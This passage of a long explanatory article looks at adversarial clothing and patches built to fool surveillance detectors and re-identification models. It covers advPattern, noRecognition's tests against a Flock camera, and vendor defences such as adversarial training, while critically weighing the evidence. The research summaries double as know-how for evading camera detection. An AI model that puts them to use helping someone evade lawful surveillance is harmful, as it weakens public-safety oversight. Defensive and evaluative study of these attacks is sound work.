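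The stored pictures usually come from a person detector, so a camera whose detector missed the wearer adds no picture of her to the search. But if two of the five cameras detected her, the software can compare those two pictures. A pattern that lowers the "person" score isn't designed to disrupt this comparison, and it may make matching easier because both pictures show the same unusual print.

To defeat re-identification, an attacker needs a different kind of pattern. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, made the first physical attack of this type. Their basic objective is

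$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{i \neq j} f\big(x_i^{\delta},\, x_j^{\delta}\big)$$

where $x_i^{\delta}$ is the wearer's picture from camera $i$ with the pattern $\delta$ on the clothes, and $f$ is the model's similarity score for two pictures. The same print has to make the wearer look like a different person on each camera. This is possible because each camera has its own angle and colours, and the pattern exaggerates the effect of those differences on the embedding.

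The team printed patterns for five people and photographed the wearers at 14 positions, roughly 5 to 10 metres from the cameras. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to an average of 27.1%. At one position almost nine metres away, the software still correctly identified the wearer in 80% of searches. Every position's result is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that the 100 searches at each position amount to five trials, one per wearer. The paper gives the average drop as 74.3% in a table but 62.2% in the text. The larger figure appears to assume that the software would have made no mistakes without the pattern.

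The attack requires far more knowledge than an ordinary pedestrian has. Wang and colleagues had full access to the re-identification model and photographed each wearer beforehand from the three campus cameras' viewpoints. They also started from pictures already cropped around a person, so they didn't test whether a detector would have found the wearer. They concede that changing one's appearance between cameras is simpler but argue that it would attract a human supervisor's attention, which is true only if someone sees the change.

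In a second version of the attack, the software returned another person, chosen by the attacker, as the top result 47.1% of the time. An operator who trusted that result would start looking for an innocent person.

Su, Li and Gong (2024) note in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* that most attacks after *advPattern* altered the digital picture. Their attack targets systems that match daytime colour pictures with infrared pictures taken at night. It generates a patch for each person from the edges in that person's pictures, without access to the target model, and they report success in both physical and digital trials. In their formulation, the patch appears in the colour picture but not the infrared one. This is realistic for many dyes, since Niu and colleagues found that a coloured print can almost disappear in near-infrared.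 That difference alone may make the wearer harder to match between day and night.

The most recent of these attacks, in Claudel, Guo and Xing's *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), is again digital. Bedfordshire Police supported the work. Although the title refers to faces, the evasion results are for pictures of whole pedestrians. The researchers trained a network to produce a patch for any given picture in one step, then tested the patches on the model used in training and on one that was not. The table shows how often the top result was correct.

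| Patch on the query picture | Known model | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Random | 98% | 96% |
| Computed | 0.9% | 5% |
| Computed to look natural | 9.2% | 87% |

The plain patch transfers very well to an unseen model, though both models were trained on the same collection of pedestrian pictures. The natural-looking patch hardly works on the unseen model. Making the patch three times smaller raised mean average precision from about 0.3% to 60%, so the software matched people fairly well again.

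These figures probably overstate what a garment could do. Claudel and colleagues describe pasting the patch onto the query picture, then comparing that picture with others of the same person without the patch. Someone who wears a patch past every camera will have it in the stored pictures too, so the software could match the patch itself. *advPattern* put the pattern in both pictures to address this problem, and its results were weaker.

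### Searching by written description

An officer doesn't need a query picture if the system accepts a written description. In Flock's FreeForm search, an officer types a phrase and the software finds footage that matches. Police have used it to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to data that 404 Media reviewed. Besides the man in the black and white hat, they searched for a "person on skateboard" and for someone in an orange vest and construction hat. Others searched for tattoos or particular sports shirts, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. A single search sometimes covered many hundreds of cameras.

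Many of these descriptions include details that a printed shirt can't change. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one search from the same data that lists a woman's race, hair colour, shirt, shorts and shoes. An adversarial shirt would change only one of those five details. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock itself advertises searches such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", but stresses that its plate-reading system does not recognise faces.

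Tools of this kind commonly use a model that converts text and pictures into embeddings, then rank the pictures by how well they match a sentence. A pattern computed to fool YOLO may have little effect on such a model. But a search by description can find someone the detector missed only if the index covers whole frames, not just detected people. Jalopnik describes FreeForm as a feature of the Condor cameras, which also offer alerts when they detect people. That makes it plausible that FreeForm indexes only detected people, but doesn't establish it.

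Flock also has a tool that searches new footage as it comes in. In 2026, journalists at Wired reconstructed part of the company's interface from the code it sends to police officers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, the interface includes a watch list that monitors several cameras for a person who fits a written description. Each additional camera an evader passes is therefore another chance of a match. The interface also warns officers about possible mistakes and blocks some search terms. The code shows which features exist, but not how accurate they are or how often officers use them.

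Wired has also reported on OS Investigate, a tool that Flock is still testing. According to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, it can search an area drawn on a map for people using only a physical description. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that 14 of the OS Investigate prompts Wired examined need no plate, name or description. The officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool can attach names and addresses to the people or vehicles it returns. Police already make some searches by behaviour. Corvin's (2026) *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* describes 1,200 logs in which they used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot.

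### Does a conspicuous garment make its wearer easier to find?

The loud patterns on adversarial clothing can make the wearer easier to find, as critics often point out, but only if the system has indexed her at least once or a human has seen her. Once she is indexed, "shirt with blurry green and pink blobs" would be an excellent search phrase for Weckert's design.

In a hypothetical example, 300 people in grey hoodies and one woman in an adversarial shirt walk past the same five cameras on one day. The systems detect 95% of the people in hoodies on each pass, but they detect the woman on only 20% of her passes.

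| Search phrase | Pictures returned, on average | Pictures of the person sought |
|---|---|---|
| "Grey hoodie" | 1,425 | About 5 |
| The printed shirt | 1 | 1 |

If the police have no description, the shirt is better for its wearer than the hoodie, because it leaves one record instead of about five. If a witness has described her clothes, the hoodie is much better, because its wearer is somewhere among 1,425 pictures. A search for the shirt leads directly to her on 67% of days, assuming each camera detects her independently of the others. The picture gives the police a time and place, and they can then look through the other four cameras' recordings by eye.

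The advantage to the searcher shrinks as more people wear similar patterns. With 300 wearers instead of one, the search would return about 300 pictures, of which on average one shows the woman. Identical shirts work best, because if each has its own pattern, an officer with one clear picture can still tell them apart, and perhaps re-identification software can too. But if the shirts are identical, a vendor needs to collect only one pattern to train against. Three hundred matching shirts at a march make it hard to follow any one person there, but someone who walks home alone in hers is again the only person on the street wearing that pattern.

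Designers have tried to make the patterns less noticeable. The *advPattern* team shaped theirs like logos or graffiti, and *AdvTiles* uses small tiles to make clothes look like ordinary camouflage. Camouflage stands out less in a town where many people wear it than in a business district, where a search for "person in camouflage jacket and trousers" might return very few results. Looking natural can also make a pattern less effective, as it did for Claudel and colleagues' patch on the unseen model.

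The objection also assumes that human viewers notice and remember an adversarial print better than other clothes. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary loud shirt as well as a grey hoodie, since plenty of people wear loud shirts. Researchers could show security guards a few minutes of footage and ask them an hour later to pick out the wearer in footage from a different camera. They could also have the wearer put on a plain jacket between the two cameras. A guard or search tool that relied on the print would then lose her, but one that used her face, shoes or companions might still find her.

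## Has any garment been shown to defeat a commercial system?

No public test shows a garment hiding its wearer from a commercial surveillance system. The closest attempt is noRecognition, a project that the American security professional Bill Swearingen presented in August 2026. He computed patterns against a detection model taken from a real camera and helped drive a patterned car past a working camera made by Flock Safety. Both tests come closer to a deployed system than a trial on a downloaded copy of YOLO, but neither put a person in printed clothes in front of a commercial system.

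The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Nearest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on an open model | The pattern can lower that model's scores | Most published papers, and most of noRecognition's tests |
| Simulation on a model taken from a device | The same, for a model that a vendor has shipped | noRecognition's test on the extracted detector |
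| Single demonstration on a working product | The product can fail at least once | The car at Def Con, but no garment |
| Controlled trial on a working product | How much more often the product fails than with ordinary clothes | None |
| Independent replication | The result does not depend on the designer's own test | None |

Xu, Hu, Zhou and their colleagues filmed real people wearing real clothes, but they used open detection models running on their own computers. Their trials show how a pattern performs on cloth, but don't establish whether it would defeat a commercial product.

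### The eleven targets

Swearingen began with a small test lab that targeted individual open-source detectors, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He later used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. His model generates a pattern, checks whether a detector still finds the object underneath, changes the pattern and tries again. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) counts 31.7 million digital tests in total. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that, according to the project, the printing and filming were simulated and the project had full access to the models' weights. More tests help the search for a pattern, but they don't make the simulation more realistic.

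hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the project on an amateur-radio site, lists the eleven targets. Five detect people, four detect faces and two compare faces. Ten of them are well-known published designs, such as YOLOv8n and ArcFace. The eleventh, labelled "f-YOLOv5", is a person detector extracted from the firmware of deployed cameras. rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*, writes that Swearingen took apart a model file from Flock's cameras called flock_yoloV5.tflite, which is presumably the same detector. If so, the name suggests that Flock adapted an open YOLO design, which makes YOLOv5 a more sensible surrogate for Flock's cameras than an outsider could have known.

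Press accounts make the list of targets sound more commercial than it is. Assodigitale includes Axon body cameras and cameras that use Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. TechSpot more carefully describes open-source algorithms, including software used in systems "associated with" those companies. The list on hamradio.my contains no model from Axon or Clearview, and a success against ArcFace doesn't establish one against Clearview.

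### What 148 out of 240 means

The project's best result on the extracted detector was 61.7% non-detection (148 of 240 test cases). The detector still found the person in the other 92 cases, even though the attacker had the model's weights and did not need the pattern to transfer from another model. The project also reports 90% non-detection on YOLOv5. The difference might mean that Flock's version is harder to fool, but the two results may come from different patterns.

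If the 240 cases were independent, the margin of error for the true rate would run from about 55% to 68%. They probably aren't independent, since such tests usually reuse the same people and poses. Choosing the best of many patterns on the same cases can also inflate the result through luck, as it can in transfer tests. According to hamradio.my, the project scores patterns on people it did not use while computing them. This is good practice, but luck can still inflate the result if the project also uses those scores to pick the best pattern.

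As another precaution, the project tests a solid black garment covering the same area as each pattern and subtracts that garment's non-detection rate from the pattern's. In an illustration from hamradio.my, black cloth hides the person 10% of the time and the pattern 65%, a gain of 55 points. But hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's rate for the extracted detector, so some unknown part of the 61.7% may come from covering the body.

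The threshold could make the attack look less effective than it is. The project's website shows a person whom the detector scores at 0.89 in an ordinary T-shirt and fails to detect in a printed one, with the threshold at 0.25. If the camera uses a higher threshold for people, it would also miss the person in some of the 92 cases where the attack failed. Printing the pattern would probably lower its success rate. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt succeeded in 74% of frames digitally and 57% on cloth. A similar proportional loss would reduce the 61.7% success rate to about 48%, though a different pattern and detector could lose much more or less.

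None of these figures is for a single pattern that works on every system. "I have beat every model I have tested," Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East, but he is still looking for a pattern that works across many models at once. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that the project itself admits no single pattern reliably fools all eleven. "Defeats eleven systems" therefore means that Swearingen has at least one pattern for each. This limitation matters on the street, where a person wears one shirt but may pass cameras from several vendors.

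The garments on sale are made in limited runs of 50 per type, with a separate pattern generated for each buyer, according to Fast Company Middle East. A successful test of one hoodie would therefore be weak evidence that another works, unless the project also measured how much its patterns vary. The project keeps its strongest patterns private, so outsiders can't check them.

### The Toyota and the Flock camera

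The project's first public test took place on 7 August 2026, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot, drawing on TechCrunch, quoted Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) says in its headline that Flock's cameras couldn't tell the Toyota was a car.

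Centrum.cz noted that there was no independent audit, raw log or full video at that stage, and Assodigitale noted that the camera's alert logs were unpublished. Assodigitale also reported that the car had passed without causing an alert, although the system kept the video. The lack of an alert is weak evidence by itself. If a plate reader raises alerts only for vehicles on a police list, an unwrapped Yaris that isn't on the list won't cause one either. Testing whether the wrap worked requires a log showing whether the software detected a vehicle.

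Donut Media's video, released around the start of September, made the result look much more limited. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three versions of the car.

| Toyota Yaris | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected it, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Failed to trigger |

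Swearingen says the camera doesn't take and save a photo if its confidence is below 75%. If he is right, the pattern only had to lower the score by somewhat more than 15 points, but covering the whole body of the car did not reliably do that. Carscoops attributes this to other cues, including the wheels and the car's heat. The camera failed only when the team also covered windows that the driver needs to see through.

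It isn't certain that the video shows the drives Swearingen described in August. TechSpot had reported that Donut Media would release video of the Def Con test, while Carscoops presents the video as a follow-up to an earlier claim. If the drives are the same, the August reports left out a condition that the success depended on.

Even the last row doesn't show how much the pattern contributed, because covering a car's windows makes it look odd whatever the wrap's colour. Carscoops mentions no test with plain vinyl over the same body and windows, which would have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of the covering. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase test, plain white paper outperformed one of the computed patches.

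A single miss establishes almost nothing about the wrap's success rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90% would take 29 misses in 29 independent passes. The team would also need repeated passes in the unwrapped car, because these cameras make mistakes on ordinary cars too. The Flock camera that hackers copied had often failed to save pictures. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says that Roseville, California, reported its Flock cameras reading plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misread plates and failed saves are different from missed cars, but they show why one missing record is hard to interpret.

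It is also unclear whether a camera that "fails to trigger" takes a photo. Swearingen's description implies that it doesn't, but the hacked camera took its pictures first and searched them for vehicles afterwards. A camera that works this way would still photograph the wrapped Yaris and keep the picture at least briefly, though the software might never upload it.

Carscoops' account of the video includes no response from Flock, which was saying little to reporters that month. Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026) quotes an automatic reply from earlier in August, in which Flock told journalists that its media team was "currently touching grass and taking a break." Flock could settle the matter by running its detector on pictures of the car and publishing the scores.

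The test is relevant to clothing mainly because the body wrap failed. Vinyl on a car is an easier surface than a T-shirt because it stays smooth and covers a large area. The camera could still detect the car from the parts the team first left uncovered, and someone in a printed T-shirt leaves their head, arms and legs uncovered. However, detecting people is a different task from detecting cars, so a pattern that fails on one could work on the other.

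The camera was also the wrong product for testing clothes, because Flock's plate readers mostly photograph vehicles. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* quotes the company as saying that its Condor camera "detects and tracks people." Having a person walk past a Condor in one of Swearingen's hoodies, and then in a plain one, would be a much more relevant test than the car.

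### Weckert's shirt and other designs

404 Media's demonstration of Simon Weckert's shirt has an advantage over a designer's own video because a reporter, Koebler, stood in front of the camera and watched the result. But Weckert had set up both the camera and the detector. Koebler also held the shirt in front of himself, so it blocked part of his body from view, and he doesn't describe trying the same thing with a plain shirt. The demonstration shows that the shirt can make one copy of YOLO fail to detect one person at close range.

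Weckert told the design magazine Dezeen that the shirt works because its strong colour changes activate the network's early layers while its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body (quoted in PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, 2026). This is plausible, but he would need to test the colours and shapes separately to know which of them matters. He also says that "the same class of AI that watches the square" helped design the shirt, though he is guessing, since he doesn't know what software the Berlin cameras run.

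Cap_able has the most developed commercial story. Its founder, Rachele Didero, patented a method with the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, and then built the brand with Federica Busani, according to Assodigitale. The knitwear is supposed to make software classify its wearer as a dog, zebra or giraffe. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Didero describes this as "confusing the algorithm." The patent protects her method, but patent offices don't test whether clothing works against security cameras. Even if software does classify wearers as animals, that doesn't protect them from face recognition.

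The closest evidence on Urban Privacy's face-covered shirts is indirect and unfavourable. Swearingen tried shirts printed with dozens of human faces and others printed with text, but abandoned both before settling on dense geometric patterns, according to rawveg's summary of a Dark Reading article. His main aim was to stop software from detecting a person. Urban Privacy's shirts are meant to disrupt face searches, so they could have some effect even if they don't prevent detection. They would have to produce enough false faces to overload the software or crowd out the real one, and a modern system may compare every face it finds.

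Clothing designed to confuse number-plate readers has better support from a deployed camera, although that evidence is accidental. In Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, the designer Kate Rose presents dresses and shirts covered in imitation number plates, some spelling out the US constitutional amendment on searches. They are meant to make plate readers record nonsense. The hacked Flock camera had mistaken bumper stickers for plates, so printed graphics clearly can produce false detections on a commercial device. But this adds entries to a database instead of keeping the wearer out of it, and Flock's servers may discard a crop that contains no readable plate.

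Schneier quotes Bell, a critic of these products, as saying that "none of these products are tried and tested." This is right about independent tests on commercial cameras, but noRecognition has run millions of simulations, so it is too strong to say that nobody has tested anything. Bell also defends the clothes as a visible sign of resistance, and Weckert says his shirt is partly meant to teach people about surveillance, but a shirt can do both without fooling a camera.

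Headlines that call the clothes useless also overstate the evidence. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* cites a T-shirt that evaded object detection 63% of the time. That test used an open detector, so it can't establish whether the shirt works on a security camera.

### When researchers tested commercial products

Researchers have tested commercial products more thoroughly in two neighbouring fields, one of which is face recognition with masks. In 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka of NIST tested 89 commercial algorithms in *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms*. They digitally drew masks onto photographs of faces and compared each masked photograph with an unmasked one of the same person. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed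 on 20% to 50% of masked faces.

An ordinary covering with no computed pattern can make a commercial product fail by hiding the part of the body that the software compares, which a pattern worn on the torso doesn't do. Results differed greatly between vendors, although all of them received the same pictures. The algorithms predated the pandemic, and vendors later trained new ones on masked faces.

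The closest comparison for adversarial patterns is with attacks on traffic-sign recognition in cars. Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and show the driver the speed limit or a stop sign. Academic researchers had reported high success rates against open sign-recognition models, using printed stickers or posters that hide a real sign or make a false one appear. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper at the NDSS security conference.

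Some attacks worked every time against one function of one commercial system, but the successes did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers suggest. A designer who had tested only the vulnerable function could truthfully have reported 100% success on a real car, even if the same attack might have been useless against another car.

The researchers identified one likely reason, which they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the place where the sign applies, so hiding the sign in later frames makes no difference. In an invented example, a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign and stores it after a single detection. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds overall only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), because it has to work on all 20 chances. Making a false sign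 appear has to work only once, so an attack that does this 10% of the time succeeds overall 88% of the time.

An adversarial garment is usually meant to hide something, which is the harder side of this asymmetry if one detection is enough to raise an alarm or start a recording. Kate Rose's imitation plates are on the easier side. The comparison isn't exact, because a sign stands still and a car may retain it for much longer than a tracker keeps track of a pedestrian. But it does show that an accurately measured high success rate on an open model can poorly predict success against a product, even when the attack fools the product's detector in most frames.

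### How much the missing tests show

The lack of a successful public test is evidence against these garments only to the extent that a working garment would probably have produced one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain garment works well on a certain product. Let $r$ be the chance that, if it did work, somebody would have published a convincing test by now, and assume that a garment that doesn't work never produces such a test. After seeing no test, the chance that it works should be

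$$\Pr(\text{works} \mid \text{no test}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{0.2\,(1-r) + 0.8}$$

| Chance that a working garment would have produced a test | Chance that it works, given that there is none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

For many products, $r$ is probably low. Some vendors sell only to police forces and businesses, and their contracts can restrict testing. Berlin's police won't name the software they use. Someone who evades a camera usually can't see the system's output to confirm it, and has little reason to tell the operator. A researcher who finds a pattern that works might keep it private so that the vendor doesn't train against it.

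Sellers of adversarial clothing would benefit from publishing a video in which a named commercial camera repeatedly misses people wearing their sweater but detects them in plain ones. The absence of such a video is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against a garment that has been on sale for years than against a design from last month. Sellers also have no reason to release footage of failures, so any demonstrations they do publish probably make the clothing look more effective than it is.

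For Flock's cameras, $r$ is higher than it used to be. Swearingen has a detection model from the cameras, money from backers and at least one working device, and journalists have run recovered models on their own test footage. If his clothes reliably hid people from that detector, he could film a controlled comparison within days. As of early September, he and Donut Media had published a test of a car, and the camera kept detecting it until they covered its windows.

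## How do vendors make their systems resistant to known patterns?

Once a pattern is public, a vendor can test whether its own detector misses people wearing it, a test that an evader cannot run. If the pattern works, the vendor can retrain the detector, add software that removes suspicious patterns from the picture, or check the detector's output against other evidence. These are all forms of hardening, which means changing a model or system so that known attacks stop working. Researchers have measured some of these defences in detail, but there is little public evidence about which ones vendors use.

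### Old patterns and recomputed ones

A defence that stops every published pattern can still fail against a new one. Researchers test for this with an adaptive attack, which is redesigned with knowledge of the defence. When they test a hardened detector, the attacker usually gets full access to the model and computes a new pattern against it.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested one hardened version of Faster R-CNN in both ways. The table gives average precision in percent, so higher numbers are better for the vendor. The clothing patterns have their own baseline because *PBCAT* tested them on rendered figures instead of the Inria photographs.

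| Pattern | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| T-SEA patch, computed on the ordinary detector | 31.7 | 90.9 |
| Natural-looking patch, computed on the ordinary detector | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| KU Leuven method, computed on each detector | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| None (rendered figures) | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| AdvTexture clothing, computed on each detector | 0.2 | 60.2 |
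| AdvCaT clothing, computed on each detector | 0.3 | 56.4 |

The two old patches lowered the hardened detector's score by 5 to 9 points. A patch recomputed against that detector lowered it by about 18 points, and recomputed clothing lowered it by 32 to 36. The comparison is rough because the old and new patches come from different methods, but it suggests that this detector resists published patches much better than it resists the general technique. Someone on the street would not have the hardened model to compute a new patch against.

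The increase from 0.2% to 60.2% probably overstates what an alarm system would gain. A detection counts toward these scores only if its box overlaps the person's true box with an IOU of at least 0.5. Hu and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN usually does draw a box around people wearing AdvTexture, but at the wrong size, so many alarms would have gone off even without the hardening.

### Training on patched images

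The most successful of these defences is adversarial training, which shows the detector attacked pictures while it is still learning. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the detector's weights, $x$ is a training picture, $y$ is the list of correct boxes, and $L$ measures how far the detector's output $f_\theta$ is from that list. The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that increases $L$ the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. The method assumes that the changes simulated in training resemble the ones attackers will use.

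PBCAT, short for "patch-based composite adversarial training", puts two kinds of damage into each picture:

1. For about half the labelled objects, it picks a square at a random spot near the middle of the object's box. If the square were always in the same place, the detector could learn to locate a person from the patch.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones, calculates how strongly each affects the detector's error, and keeps the 32 with the most effect.
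3. It changes the colours in those 32 squares, by up to a quarter of the full range, to increase the error.
4. It adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each colour value by at most 1.6% of the range.
5. It updates the detector to draw the correct boxes anyway.

The faint noise is surprisingly important. When Li and colleagues trained with plain square patches alone, the detector scored 35.4% against a recomputed KU Leuven patch, slightly worse than with no defence, and below 2% against both kinds of clothing. Adding the noise raised the score against the patch to 72.8%, but the scores against clothing only to 24.9% and 19.5%. The rest of the improvement came from choosing the most damaging small squares.

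Doubling the width of the square training patches lowered the score against the KU Leuven patch from 78.3% to 63.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch obscures too much of the object and that the model has too little capacity to handle this. If they are right about capacity, the small models that run inside cameras may benefit less from this training than the model they tested.

The training lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary Inria photographs by 0.8 points. It took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for an earlier form of adversarial training. The detector should run as fast as before because only its weights have changed.

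Other detectors gained less. FCOS improved from 53.9% to 58.0% against the KU Leuven patch, and DN-DETR, a transformer detector, reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model, because their method starts from a network that has already been adversarially trained on a very large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO. They expect the method to work on YOLO too, given enough computing power. This matters for surveillance because a model file from Flock's cameras, described by rawveg, has "yoloV5" in its name. A vendor with a model like that would have to do the computationally intensive initial training itself.

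The team also ran the hardened detector on four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. The hardened detector found the wearer in most frames, while the ordinary detector often failed to. The team gives no frame counts. Both clothing designs predate the defence, so the videos show resistance only to known patterns.

### Finding the pattern and removing it

Some defences clean up the image before it reaches the detector. The software looks for an area with unusually sharp colour changes or unusual disorder, then smooths or blanks it out. If it blanks out a patch on someone's chest, the detector can often still recognise the partly covered person. This approach assumes the pattern stands out from its surroundings and covers only a small part of the body.

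The table gives Li and colleagues' results for several defences of this general type, again as average precision on Faster R-CNN. The attacker knew about the defence in every case.

| Defence | No attack | KU Leuven method | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| LGS: smooths areas with sharp colour changes | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| SAC: finds the patch with a second network and blanks it | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
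| Jedi: blanks areas of high disorder | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| FNC: limits unusually strong signals inside the detector | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 |
| AD-YOLO: learns "adversarial patch" as an extra class | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

Jedi was the most effective add-on defence against the patch, although the paper's text ranks SAC first. The detector performed worse with LGS than with no defence. AD-YOLO lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points and raised accuracy under attack by less than 2 points.

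None of the add-on defences did much against AdvTexture. When a pattern covers the whole outfit, there is no small area to remove, and blanking the outfit would also remove most of the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports that, in filmed tests, one outfit succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Faster R-CNN and at least 64% of the time against each of nine defended versions.

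A vendor might still find a patch detector useful. Most people who buy a printed shirt can't recompute its pattern, so software that recognises a design could keep working against shirts already printed with it. The software could also alert the operator when it finds such a shirt, but the operator would then have to tolerate false alerts about ordinary loud shirts.

### Combining detectors, sensors and frames

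An operator can run two different detectors and accept a detection from either. This assumes that a pattern made to fool one won't fool the other. Li and colleagues' tests of hardened versions of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR offer some support for this. The detectors scored 56.3% to 77.6% against patches computed on themselves, and 59.9% to 83.1% against patches computed on one of the others. The benefit varied widely between pairs, and an attacker with access to both detectors could compute a pattern against both. Running a second detector also roughly doubles the processing and adds its own false alarms.

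Vendors can also add a thermal camera, since ordinary dye doesn't show in a thermal image. This requires a second sensor at every site, and attackers have already started to adapt, for example with Long and colleagues' heated T-shirt.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that software could track people over time and flag suspicious identity switches and broken paths, but they give no figures for how many attacks this would catch. A simple version might flag any person-sized object that moves at walking pace for two seconds without being detected as a person. The software can find a broken path only if the garment fails in some frames. If the garment works in every frame, the system would need separate software to detect the movement.

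The main drawback of such a check is false flags. If 5,000 people pass a camera each day and the rule wrongly flags 1% of them, a guard has to review 50 false flags a day. If someone in an adversarial garment passes once a month, the guard will see about 1,500 false flags for each real one and may well stop checking them.

Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend layering several partial defences because a defence that works for one garment or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance. They describe surveillance defences as more fragmented than the research on attacks. They think the main open question is how the layers work together in a complete system.

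### Defences with a guarantee

The results so far show only that a defence withstood the attacks it was tested against. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern below a stated size can change the system's output.

One method, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), moves a mask over the picture through a set of positions chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the model classifies the picture correctly under every pair of these masks, the method is certain to return the right answer whatever the patch looks like. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on pictures without a patch was 83.9%.

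That guarantee applies to naming one object in a picture, not to finding people in a street scene, and its 2% limit is small. A patterned shirt and trousers exceed it on someone whose body fills a tenth of the picture. The method is also slow because the model has to analyse many masked copies of each picture. If a camera needs 50 milliseconds per picture, 36 copies take 1.8 seconds. Li and colleagues dismiss certified methods as impractical because they tolerate only tiny changes and take too long to run.

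### What vendors are known to do

Vendors routinely retrain their models, whether or not they worry about adversarial clothing. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes part of that process. Flock had accidentally exposed its training guides and a panel that tracked the workers labelling its footage. Some of these workers were in the Philippines, and many found the job through the freelance platform Upwork.

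According to the extract in Slashdot's post of the same title, the workers classified vehicles by make, colour and type, transcribed number plates and labelled sounds. The panel showed that they sometimes completed thousands of labels in two days. A letter from a City of Berkeley commission says workers also distinguish, for example, a tree from a person.

A process like this could correct the mistakes that an adversarial garment causes. A worker who sees a woman in a patterned shirt will label her as a person, and the company can train the next version of its detector on that label. But if the company collects only pictures in which its detector found something, a picture of a person it missed completely may never reach the worker. To find such pictures, the company would have to sample at random or look for places where two models disagree.

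None of these accounts mentions workers relabelling missed people, and none of the reporting on Flock or noRecognition shows a vendor retraining its model on a published garment. Centrum.cz reports that Swearingen withholds his strongest patterns because camera operators could train on them, but this doesn't show that any operator has. Vendors may still have retrained their models without saying so, since a company could paste a published pattern onto its training pictures in an afternoon.

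Outsiders could check whether an update makes a camera resistant to a known pattern by testing the same camera with the same shirt before and after the update. Some vendors make this difficult. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, says it offered for two years to buy Flock's products at full price and that Flock blocked every attempt. IPVM did test number-plate readers from seven other companies, including Axis, Motorola and Verkada.

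### How face recognition adapted to masks

When people began wearing face masks, vendors measurably adapted their algorithms. In NIST's July 2020 test, even the best pre-pandemic algorithms failed to match about 5% of masked faces.

At the end of November, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka published a second report, *Face recognition accuracy with face masks using post-COVID-19 algorithms*, which added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, and some developers had cut their error rates by up to 90%. NIST did not know which developers had designed their software with masks in mind, but the gains were so large that many probably had.

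The change took about eight months. Hardening a system against a published shirt would be a similar technical job. A developer can draw masks onto existing photographs, as NIST did for its test, and can paste on a printed pattern just as easily.

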